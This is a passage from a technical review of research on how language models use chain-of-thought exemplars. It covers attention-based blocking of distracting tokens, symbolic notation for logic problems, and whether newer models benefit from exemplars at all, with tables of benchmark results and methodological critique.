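These runs also provide a rough baseline for the kappa scores in the PaLM study. The distribution of results implies that two of the exemplars led to the same result on about 77% of the questions, or a kappa of roughly 0.47. Kappa was 0.48 for PaLM-62B with numbers and Greek letters. The comparison is loose because Llama had one exemplar and PaLM had eight, but it suggests that much of the change in PaLM's answers might have occurred with any change to the exemplars.

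### Finding and blocking distracting tokens

To see how a token like 160 affects the output, Yan and colleagues combined attention with gradients. For each token that the model wrote, they calculated

$$S=\Big|\sum_h A_h\odot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\Big|$$

in every layer. Here $A_h$ contains the attention weights of head $h$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the token the model wrote, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A score is high if heads attend from one token to another and a small change in those weights would affect the output. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they calculated the scores at every step, because an exemplar may affect the reasoning without directly affecting the final answer.

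In the sprinkles question, the 160 strongly influenced the next token in layer 15, although it had taken in little information from other tokens in earlier layers. A model can easily use a vector in the wrong problem if it contains "160" but little about quarters. In two correctly answered questions, the influential exemplar tokens had first gathered information from surrounding tokens. Yan and colleagues concluded that tokens that mostly retain their own content are the most likely to distract a model.

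Calculating gradients at every step is slow, so their method instead uses the attention a token gives to itself, averaged over all heads in a layer. If this average is above an equal share, $1/n$ for the $n$th token of an exemplar, the method blocks the token by zeroing the attention it receives from the model's current output position in every head of that layer. For example, it blocks the 20th token if the average is above 0.05. It never blocks the first token of the prompt, because it serves as an attention sink.

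Self-attention is a rough guide to how much information a token has gathered. A token that gives most of its attention to the sink will have low self-attention even if it gathers nothing. The check also uses self-attention from one layer at a time, so it may block a token that gathered a lot of information in lower layers.

### Accuracy after blocking

The table shows percent accuracy with four exemplars, before and after blocking. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems. The last task is to join the final letters of several words.

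| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 40.9 → 46.9 | 66.1 → 66.5 |
| GSM8K | 70.3 → 71.2 | 91.3 → 91.3 |
| Common sense | 71.2 → 74.3 | 77.3 → 78.6 |
| Dates | 64.0 → 65.6 | 87.6 → 88.0 |
| Sports | 95.6 → 96.0 | 97.2 → 98.0 |
| Last letters | 58.7 → 62.0 | 84.0 → 85.3 |

Most of these gains are small. The largest, on AQuA, amounts to 15 of 254 questions, and the paper doesn't test whether the differences exceed chance. The consistency of the results is more convincing. On GSM8K, Yan and colleagues also tried three models with one to six exemplars, either chosen at random or matched to the test question. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons and stayed the same in the other two, with an average gain of 1.6 points. The gain was slightly larger with matched exemplars, perhaps because a number from a similar problem is easier to confuse with one in the question.

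They also built two test sets for Llama 3 8B. The first contained 146 questions that the model had always solved. The second contained 347 questions that it had solved more than 90% of the time, each paired with an exemplar that had made it fail. Blocking the selected tokens clearly improved results on the second set and hardly affected the first. When they blocked all attention from the output position to the exemplar, distraction also decreased, but the model failed many of the questions it had always solved and wrote out its reasoning less often. Direct attention to exemplars therefore seems to help the model reason in steps.

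The improvement on the second set is weaker evidence than it looks because the set contains only failures, so no disturbance to the model could lower its score. The study did not include a control that blocked the same number of randomly chosen tokens, which would have shown whether the choice of tokens matters.

Yan and colleagues examined 180 of these failures by hand and attributed about 60% to distraction. The model had visibly used information from the exemplar in only 17. In one, it correctly calculated that schools had sent 48 people to a basketball tournament, then added the exemplar's closing sentence about two people who took 39 months to write their books. The rest were 41 calculation errors, 57 wrong reasoning steps and 65 cases of endless repetition. The 60% estimate is uncertain because it depends on a closer look at only ten cases of each type.

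### Which tokens the method blocks

With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K prompts with one exemplar, the method blocked an average of 25 of the 161 exemplar tokens. The equals sign was the most common, at 9.4% of blocked tokens, followed by the double angle bracket that opens a calculator note in GSM8K's solutions (8.3%). The top ten also included the division, multiplication, plus and minus signs, but only one number, 2. Numbers as a group may still account for a large share, because they are spread over many different tokens.

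Under the 2022 study's definitions, equals signs and operators are part of the pattern, not symbols. A model does better when the method reduces attention to these parts of the pattern, but the method cuts only the direct route from those tokens to the output, and only in some layers. Other exemplar tokens can still carry information from the equation.

Yan and colleagues changed attention and measured the effect, so their evidence is stronger than the PaLM heatmaps. The sprinkles question is a clear exception to the pattern that exact symbols don't matter, since the model used the exemplar's number. The stray Greek letters in PaLM-62B's answers may have been similar mistakes. Such mistakes could occur even though solve rates are nearly equal, because an exemplar with numbers may mislead the model on some questions and one with letters may mislead it on others. Finding out how often the exact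 symbol matters would require replacing 160 with a letter and rerunning the same questions.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tried the full block on a simpler task, sorting 204 Ukrainian news texts by topic without reasoning steps. A compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.3% without exemplars and 55.9% with them. Keeping the exemplars but blocking all attention to them from the last token raised accuracy to 59.3%. Blocking therefore gained only seven texts, and the exemplars could still influence the answer through the tokens of the news text, which had attended to them.

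Ovcharov's comparison of ten models is more relevant to the attention shares in the PaLM study. The share of the last token's attention that went to the exemplars had almost no correlation (0.02) with how much they helped, so it was a poor measure of their usefulness, at least in this task.

### A notation for logical steps

The third study builds on a prompt format from Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*. In one of their benchmarks, ProofWriter, a model reads a list of facts and rules, such as "Rough things are blue", and decides whether a statement like "Gary is red" is true, false or unknown. The format labels every fact and rule (Rule1, Rule2 and so on) and writes the reasoning in the exemplars a little like computer code:

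`F(KB("Gary is rough"), Rule8) => "Gary is blue"`

This line applies rule 8 to the known fact that Gary is rough and concludes that he is blue. KB stands for knowledge base, a list of known facts that the model updates after each step. The table compares the percent accuracy of this format with that of ordinary chains of thought.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B: ordinary / notation | Qwen3 14B: ordinary / notation |
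|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 44.8 / 68.7 | 62.7 / 77.0 |
| ProntoQA | 74.0 / 89.0 | 97.2 / 97.8 |
| Logical Deduction | 58.0 / 59.3 | 81.7 / 86.3 |
| FOLIO | 56.9 / 55.9 | 74.0 / 65.2 |

The notation helped on three benchmarks but not on FOLIO, whose problems involve real people and facts. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an ordinary chain of thought can bring in outside knowledge, for instance that the tennis player Djokovic is famous, while the notation restricts the model to the stated rules.

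The researchers call the format "symbolic", but its arrows and KB lists mark the structure of an argument. In the 2022 study, these marks would count as part of a pattern. The gains are therefore evidence that structure matters, though the format also makes the model keep a record of what it has inferred, which ordinary chains of thought may not do. When the researchers removed the KB lists, performance fell.

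### Anchor, aggregation and copy heads

In January 2026, the same researchers looked for traces of this structure in attention. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026), they plotted attention heads from the last layer of Qwen3-8B while it solved a ProofWriter problem, and described three types of head.

| Type | What attends to what | Proposed function |
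|---|---|---|
| Anchor head | Each token attends mostly to itself | Keeps information about a fact |
| Aggregation head | Many later tokens attend to the same earlier token | Makes a new conclusion available to later steps |
| Copy head | Each token of a repeated phrase attends to its earlier counterpart | Copies a conclusion into the knowledge base |

Arrows and other signs received far less attention than words such as "Gary" and "round".

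The researchers write that the notation produces these patterns, but they plotted the heads only for prompts in that notation, so the same heads might behave similarly with ordinary chains of thought. An anchor head, for example, resembles the head in the last layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the current token and has nothing to do with logic. In this part of the study, they only observe attention, as with the PaLM heatmaps, though their plots usefully show individual heads.

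To classify heads automatically, Nguyen and colleagues mark every attention weight above a threshold (0.04 by default), then calculate the share of marks at $(i,j)$ that have another mark at $(i+1,j+1)$, where $i$ is the attending token and $j$ the token it attends to. If the only marks come from a copied phrase of three tokens, the share is 2/3. They treat a head as an anchor or copy head if its share is above 0.3. But a head that always attends to the previous token would score close to 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish copying from a fixed positional pattern.

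### Linking a rule's label to its text

In a long chain of reasoning, a label such as Rule14 may be far from the rule it refers to. Nguyen and colleagues tried to strengthen the link by changing the scores in the anchor and copy heads, before the softmax. From a label to the text of its own rule, the new score is

$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+c\,m+b$$

where $m$ is the median of the head's scores and the default settings are $c=1$ and $b=0$. From a label to the text of any other rule, the score becomes minus infinity. If the median is positive, this bonus raises the weight on the rule's own text. If it is negative, the weight falls, which is the opposite of what the researchers want.

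They made the change only while the model read the prompt. A label comes before the text of its rule and can't attend to it from there, so the bonus can take effect only where the label appears again, which in these prompts is in the exemplars' reasoning. The change strengthens links inside the exemplars but only reduces the attention that the test question's labels give to other rules. The table shows accuracy before and after the change.

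| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 2 32B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 79.7 → 82.5 | 65.0 → 67.5 | 76.3 → 76.3 |
| ProntoQA | 99.2 → 99.4 | 92.6 → 93.0 | 99.4 → 99.0 |
| Logical Deduction | 88.0 → 89.7 | 51.3 → 54.3 | 91.7 → 92.3 |
| FOLIO | 69.6 → 71.1 | 64.2 → 64.2 | 70.6 → 72.1 |

The researchers also tested a shorter version of the notation, including on GSM8K. Across all 27 comparisons, accuracy rose in 23 and fell in two. On GSM8K, the gains were at most half a point, or six questions. The attention change adds little compared with the notation itself, which raised ProofWriter scores by 14 to 24 points over ordinary chains of thought.

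The results don't confirm that anchor and copy heads have a special role in logic. Changing the scores in all heads, or only in aggregation heads, also helped the two 32-billion-parameter models, although the effects were less consistent across models. The comparison with aggregation heads is also uncertain because the printed formulas for the two scores that distinguish them from other heads appear to be swapped.

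This second part of the study does change attention and measure the effect. It gives some support to the idea that models can use symbols as placeholders, since a label like Rule14 has no meaning apart from the rule it points to. If only the link to the rule matters, α should work as well as Rule14. But Nguyen and colleagues never swapped the labels, so they didn't directly test whether the choice of label matters.

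### The right attention with the wrong content

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates where a head reads from what it copies, which none of the three studies does. They gave models GSM8K questions with typing errors in a tenth of the words, then restored the clean question's attention scores, its token vectors, or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered. A negative figure means the model did worse than with the errors alone.

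| Restored | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −41% | −25% | −59% |
| Token vectors | +56% | +25% | −27% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% |

Each figure comes from only 100 questions, and some are very uncertain, including the −25% for Mistral. A fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, lost too little accuracy for a reliable estimate. In Llama, the errors had lowered accuracy by 34 points, and restoring attention alone lowered it by about 14 more. The heads then attended to the right places but copied damaged words.

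Zhu and colleagues also reduced attention to tokens whose vectors differed most from the average. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points, whereas Yan and colleagues had slightly raised it by blocking exemplar tokens. The results probably differ because a model needs the affected words in the question to solve the problem, but can often do without a particular token in an exemplar.

Forcing the attention weights from the normal exemplars onto the ones with Greek letters would be the same kind of experiment. The results with typing errors show that answers can differ even when the attention weights match, if the contents differ. They don't show that Greek letters do the same harm as typing errors.

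## Whether newer models use the exemplars at all

A symbol swap can show how a model treats symbols only if the model uses the exemplars. PaLM-62B did use them for maths, since exemplars with chains of thought raised its solve rate by 17 points over exemplars without them. Newer models have seen so many worked solutions in training that they often reason step by step without exemplars. If an exemplar makes no difference to such a model, swapping the exemplar's symbols won't either.

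### GSM8K and MATH with and without exemplars

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether open models use the exemplars. The models were Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2, Ministral 8B, and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. The questions were the GSM8K test set and 5,000 high-school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Every prompt, including the zero-shot prompts, which have no exemplars, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the comparison measures the effect of the exemplars rather than of writing out the reasoning.

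Most of the recent models did at least as well without exemplars as with eight, whichever of seven methods the researchers used to choose them. Llama 3.1 8B got 86% of GSM8K questions right in both cases, missing 183 without exemplars and 182 with eight. When the researchers varied the number of exemplars for Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, nearly every prompt with exemplars scored lower on MATH than the prompt without them, and the few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points. But exemplars clearly helped Llama 3.2 1B, which is very small, and Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, which are older.

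Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. The models they tested included Mathstral, which was trained specially for maths. The table shows percent accuracy. The second column is for prompts that add only the words "Let's think step by step", and the last is for prompts with exemplars whose solutions the model wrote itself.

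| Model | Question only | "Step by step" | Eight GSM8K exemplars | Eight own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 73.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 86.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 75.8 |

GSM8K exemplars raised Llama's score by 12.5 points, but a five-word instruction raised it slightly more. The exemplars probably did little beyond getting the model to write out its steps. Writing out the steps still helps a lot. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23.1% of GSM8K questions without written reasoning and 91.1% with it.

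### Correct answers in the wrong format

Some earlier comparisons made zero-shot prompting look worse than it was. OpenCompass, a program for testing language models, takes the last number in a GSM8K response as the answer. Cheng and colleagues show a response that gave the correct answer, 6, in a box, but the program extracted 12 instead. Exemplars reduce such errors because models copy the form of the exemplars' closing sentence, which ends with the answer.

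When the researchers made the program read the number in the box, zero-shot scores rose above all the others. Their first plot exaggerates this lead because they corrected only the zero-shot scores in it. In the later comparisons, including the ones above, they corrected the other scores too.

The scoring method can greatly change how much exemplars appear to help. Pushkin and colleagues first scored Qwen2.5 7B with a rule that looks for GSM8K's own answer marker, four hash signs before the number. Accuracy was 3.0% with one exemplar and 81.1% with sixteen. When they instead asked the model to restate its final answer, accuracy was 86.9% with one exemplar and 84.5% with sixteen, so the model had learned from the extra exemplars only where to put the answer.

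Showing the expected answer format can't easily explain PaLM-62B's 17 points, because both kinds of exemplar in that comparison, with and without reasoning, ended with a sentence like "The answer is 9".

### Replacing the reasoning with XXX

To find out why exemplars didn't help, Cheng and colleagues corrupted them and ran Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 72B again on both benchmarks. They used traditional exemplars, exemplars with solutions by the stronger Qwen2.5-Max, and exemplars with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They damaged each kind in three ways:

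- replacing a random half of the tokens with "XXX"
- shuffling all the words
- replacing every word with "XXX"

In most cases accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5 72B sometimes did slightly better with half the exemplar tokens missing than with all of them. PaLM-62B was far more sensitive. Shuffling the words of the reasoning removed more than half of its gain in maths.

In the sample prompts, the noise affects only the exemplar's solution, so "every word" overstates it. The exemplar's question and the instruction to reason step by step remain, and the instruction appears again after the test question. The result shows that these models can do without the written solution, but not that they ignore the rest of the exemplar.

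Even so, it makes a symbol swap almost uninformative on these models and benchmarks. Shuffling destroys the equations and the order of the steps as well as the symbols' places in them. If Qwen2.5 solves as many problems after shuffling, it will presumably also do so with α + λ = π in the exemplars, and that success would not show whether the model abstracts. By the same reasoning, one could call the model indifferent to patterns.

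### Plots of attention to the exemplars

Cheng and colleagues also plotted attention in Qwen2.5 7B. Their main plots show one head in the last layer on one randomly chosen GSM8K question. The model's output tokens attended weakly to the exemplars and more strongly to the instruction and the test question. A single exemplar written by DeepSeek-R1 received slightly more attention but didn't noticeably improve accuracy. They infer that the model "largely ignores exemplars" and relies on the prompt template. In the appendix, they average over the heads of each layer and again find little attention to the exemplars on both benchmarks.

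These plots have most of the weaknesses of the PaLM heatmaps, including that each covers a single question and averages over heads. The last layer is also a poor place to look for the influence of exemplars, because heads in lower layers may already have copied information from the exemplars to the test question. A comparison with irrelevant text of the same length would have been useful, since heads that favour nearby tokens would give little weight to any text at the start of the prompt.

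The colours are another problem, because they show a logarithm of the attention weight $a$:

$$c=1+\frac{\max\big(\ln(a+10^{-7}),\,-15\big)}{15}$$

This makes small weights visible, but a reader can't add up the colours to work out how much attention a whole region receives. The table gives an invented example, in which the remaining attention goes to the first token.

| Region | Tokens | Weight per token | Total weight | Colour value |
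|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Instruction and test question | 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The exemplars would look clearly bluer, which means less attention, although in total they receive three quarters as much as the other region.

Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, measured attention to exemplars more systematically. They had Llama 3.1 8B invent and solve a problem before the test question, either in the same response or in a separate one whose result they then inserted as an exemplar. Averaged over each answer, attention to the invented problem was higher when the model had written it in the same response (p < 10⁻¹⁰). GSM8K accuracy was also higher, at 16.5%, compared with 11.6% for the inserted exemplar and 12.1% for no exemplar. This is consistent with models attending more to examples they use, but the researchers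 didn't manipulate attention to test whether it affected accuracy. The scores are also so low for this model that it probably answered without writing out its reasoning.

### Equal scores with different answers

If Llama 3.1 8B had ignored its exemplars, it would have given the same answers with and without them, because Cheng and colleagues always used the model's most likely next token. But it failed 91 questions in both cases, 92 only without exemplars, and 91 only with them. Agreement between the two sets of results had a kappa of about 0.42, slightly lower than for PaLM-62B with numbers and Greek letters or for two different exemplars in the runs by Yan and colleagues.

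Cheng and colleagues attribute this to subtle effects of the exemplars on the model's internal activations. So the exemplars influenced the answers but did not help overall.

Mathstral's results also count against the idea that strong models ignore exemplars. Its score fell about 11 points when the exemplars used GSM8K's own solutions, but hardly at all when they used solutions Mathstral had written. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that adapting to an unfamiliar style and format distracts the model from the problem. They overstate a similar claim about Qwen, writing that GSM8K exemplars limited it to 83.4%, when their own results include 87.6% with four exemplars, only a point below its score without any.

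A sentiment test gives stronger evidence that a model can use exemplars even when they hardly raise its score. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. It scored 98.2% without exemplars and 98.9% with 32 of them. The researchers then edited all 32 to reverse their sentiment, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and corrected the labels to match. Accuracy fell to 66.0%. When they replaced the sentences with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, accuracy was still 95.1%.

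### Why a symbol swap needs a run without exemplars

A run without exemplars shows how much there is to lose. With accuracy $A$ measured against that run, the share of the gain kept is

$$\frac{A_{\text{changed}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{normal}}-A_{\text{none}}}$$

When normal exemplars don't help, the denominator is close to zero and the share has no meaning.

Qiu and colleagues provide the numbers for such a comparison on hard logic puzzles from ProverQA. They gave the models eight exemplars with reasoning, then added irrelevant facts to all eight and shuffled their premises, leaving the reasoning and answers unchanged. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

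| Model | No exemplars | Normal | Changed | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 77% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 | No gain |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 | 90% |

The change reduced both Gemma models' performance only slightly, but this doesn't show that they are equally robust, because the first column shows that only the smaller model had gained anything from the exemplars. The smaller model's result is evidence that the added facts and the order of the premises don't matter much. The larger model's result doesn't show why the change had so little effect.

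The table also limits how far the conclusion from GSM8K applies. Qwen2.5 72B did not need intact exemplars for school maths, but it gained 16 points from them here. Part of the gain may again come from the answer format, because the prompts asked for a structured answer. But the gain was only about five points on the medium puzzles, which used the same format, so format alone is unlikely to explain the 16-point gain.

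The baseline for PaLM-62B was direct prompting, which includes exemplars but leaves out their reasoning. This is the right baseline for measuring what the reasoning contributes, and the gain over it shows that PaLM did not ignore the reasoning. But if that gain came largely from a cue to write out steps, keeping 90% of it with Greek letters is weak evidence that PaLM understood the letters as quantities.

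Removing exemplars also shortens the prompt, and prompt length alone can affect a model. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B wrote an average of 8,003 tokens of reasoning on competition problems, but 3,762 when the input was long. A second baseline that replaces the exemplars with irrelevant text of the same length would separate the effect of length from that of the exemplars.

### Models trained to reason

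Many models since DeepSeek-R1 write long reasoning before every answer, so they need exemplars even less as a cue. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that exemplars made such models worse. They tested Qwen3 models and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions on the AIME 2025 maths competition and difficult science questions from GPQA. Each exemplar combined a problem similar to the test question with DeepSeek-R1's solution to that problem. One exemplar lowered AIME accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35.

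One cause was copying. For example, an exemplar and a test question both involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied the exemplar's plan to split them into two groups with equal sums, although the new problem was about divisibility by 22. The exact symbols may matter here, because the shared digits made the problems look alike. The models also failed to transfer useful strategies. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 first compare the two problems and note what carried over, then solve the new one without seeing the exemplar's solution, its AIME score rose from 34% to 48%. The exemplars contained something useful, though the extra steps may account for part of the gain.

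*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend with many more exemplars. Qwen3 14B solved 66.2% of geometry problems with 16 exemplars and 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning became 24% shorter. Two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B, also improved with more exemplars, but Llama 3.3 70B, which was not trained as a reasoning model, sometimes got worse. The geometry comparison starts at 16 exemplars, so it doesn't show whether 128 are better than none.

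The choice of exemplars may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues retrieved similar problems as exemplars. Chung and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks the most similar exemplars did worse than unselected or dissimilar ones, because problems that look alike may need different methods.

### Tasks where exemplars still help

Exemplars seem to help more when a task has unusual rules or an output that is hard to describe. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, going from one exemplar to four raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 81.9% to 88.6% with its reasoning mode on, and from 89.9% to 95.2% with it off. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) found that adding a first example for each difficulty level raised the rank correlation for ordering texts by 0.080 when models answered directly, but by only 0.016 when they used built-in reasoning. *Overcome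 Training Priors* (2026) found that exemplars can also help models that process images, for example when a picture contradicts what a model has learned to expect, but that switching on reasoning brought no consistent further gain.

Calendar and time problems are the most relevant to the 2022 study. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), eight exemplars of the same problem type raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 12.0% to 41.4%, although some of this gain may reflect formatting, since only exact matches counted. GPT-5-nano seemed to get worse with more exemplars, falling from 76.6% with two to 65.8% with eight. But the runs on commercial models were missing 22 of 500 answers with two exemplars and 88 with eight, and the researchers counted these as wrong. If those counts apply to GPT-5-nano, about 80% of the answers it gave were correct in both cases.

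Such problems would be better than GSM8K for repeating the symbol swap on a newer model, because exemplars still make a difference on them and replacing the dates removed more than half of PaLM-62B's gain.
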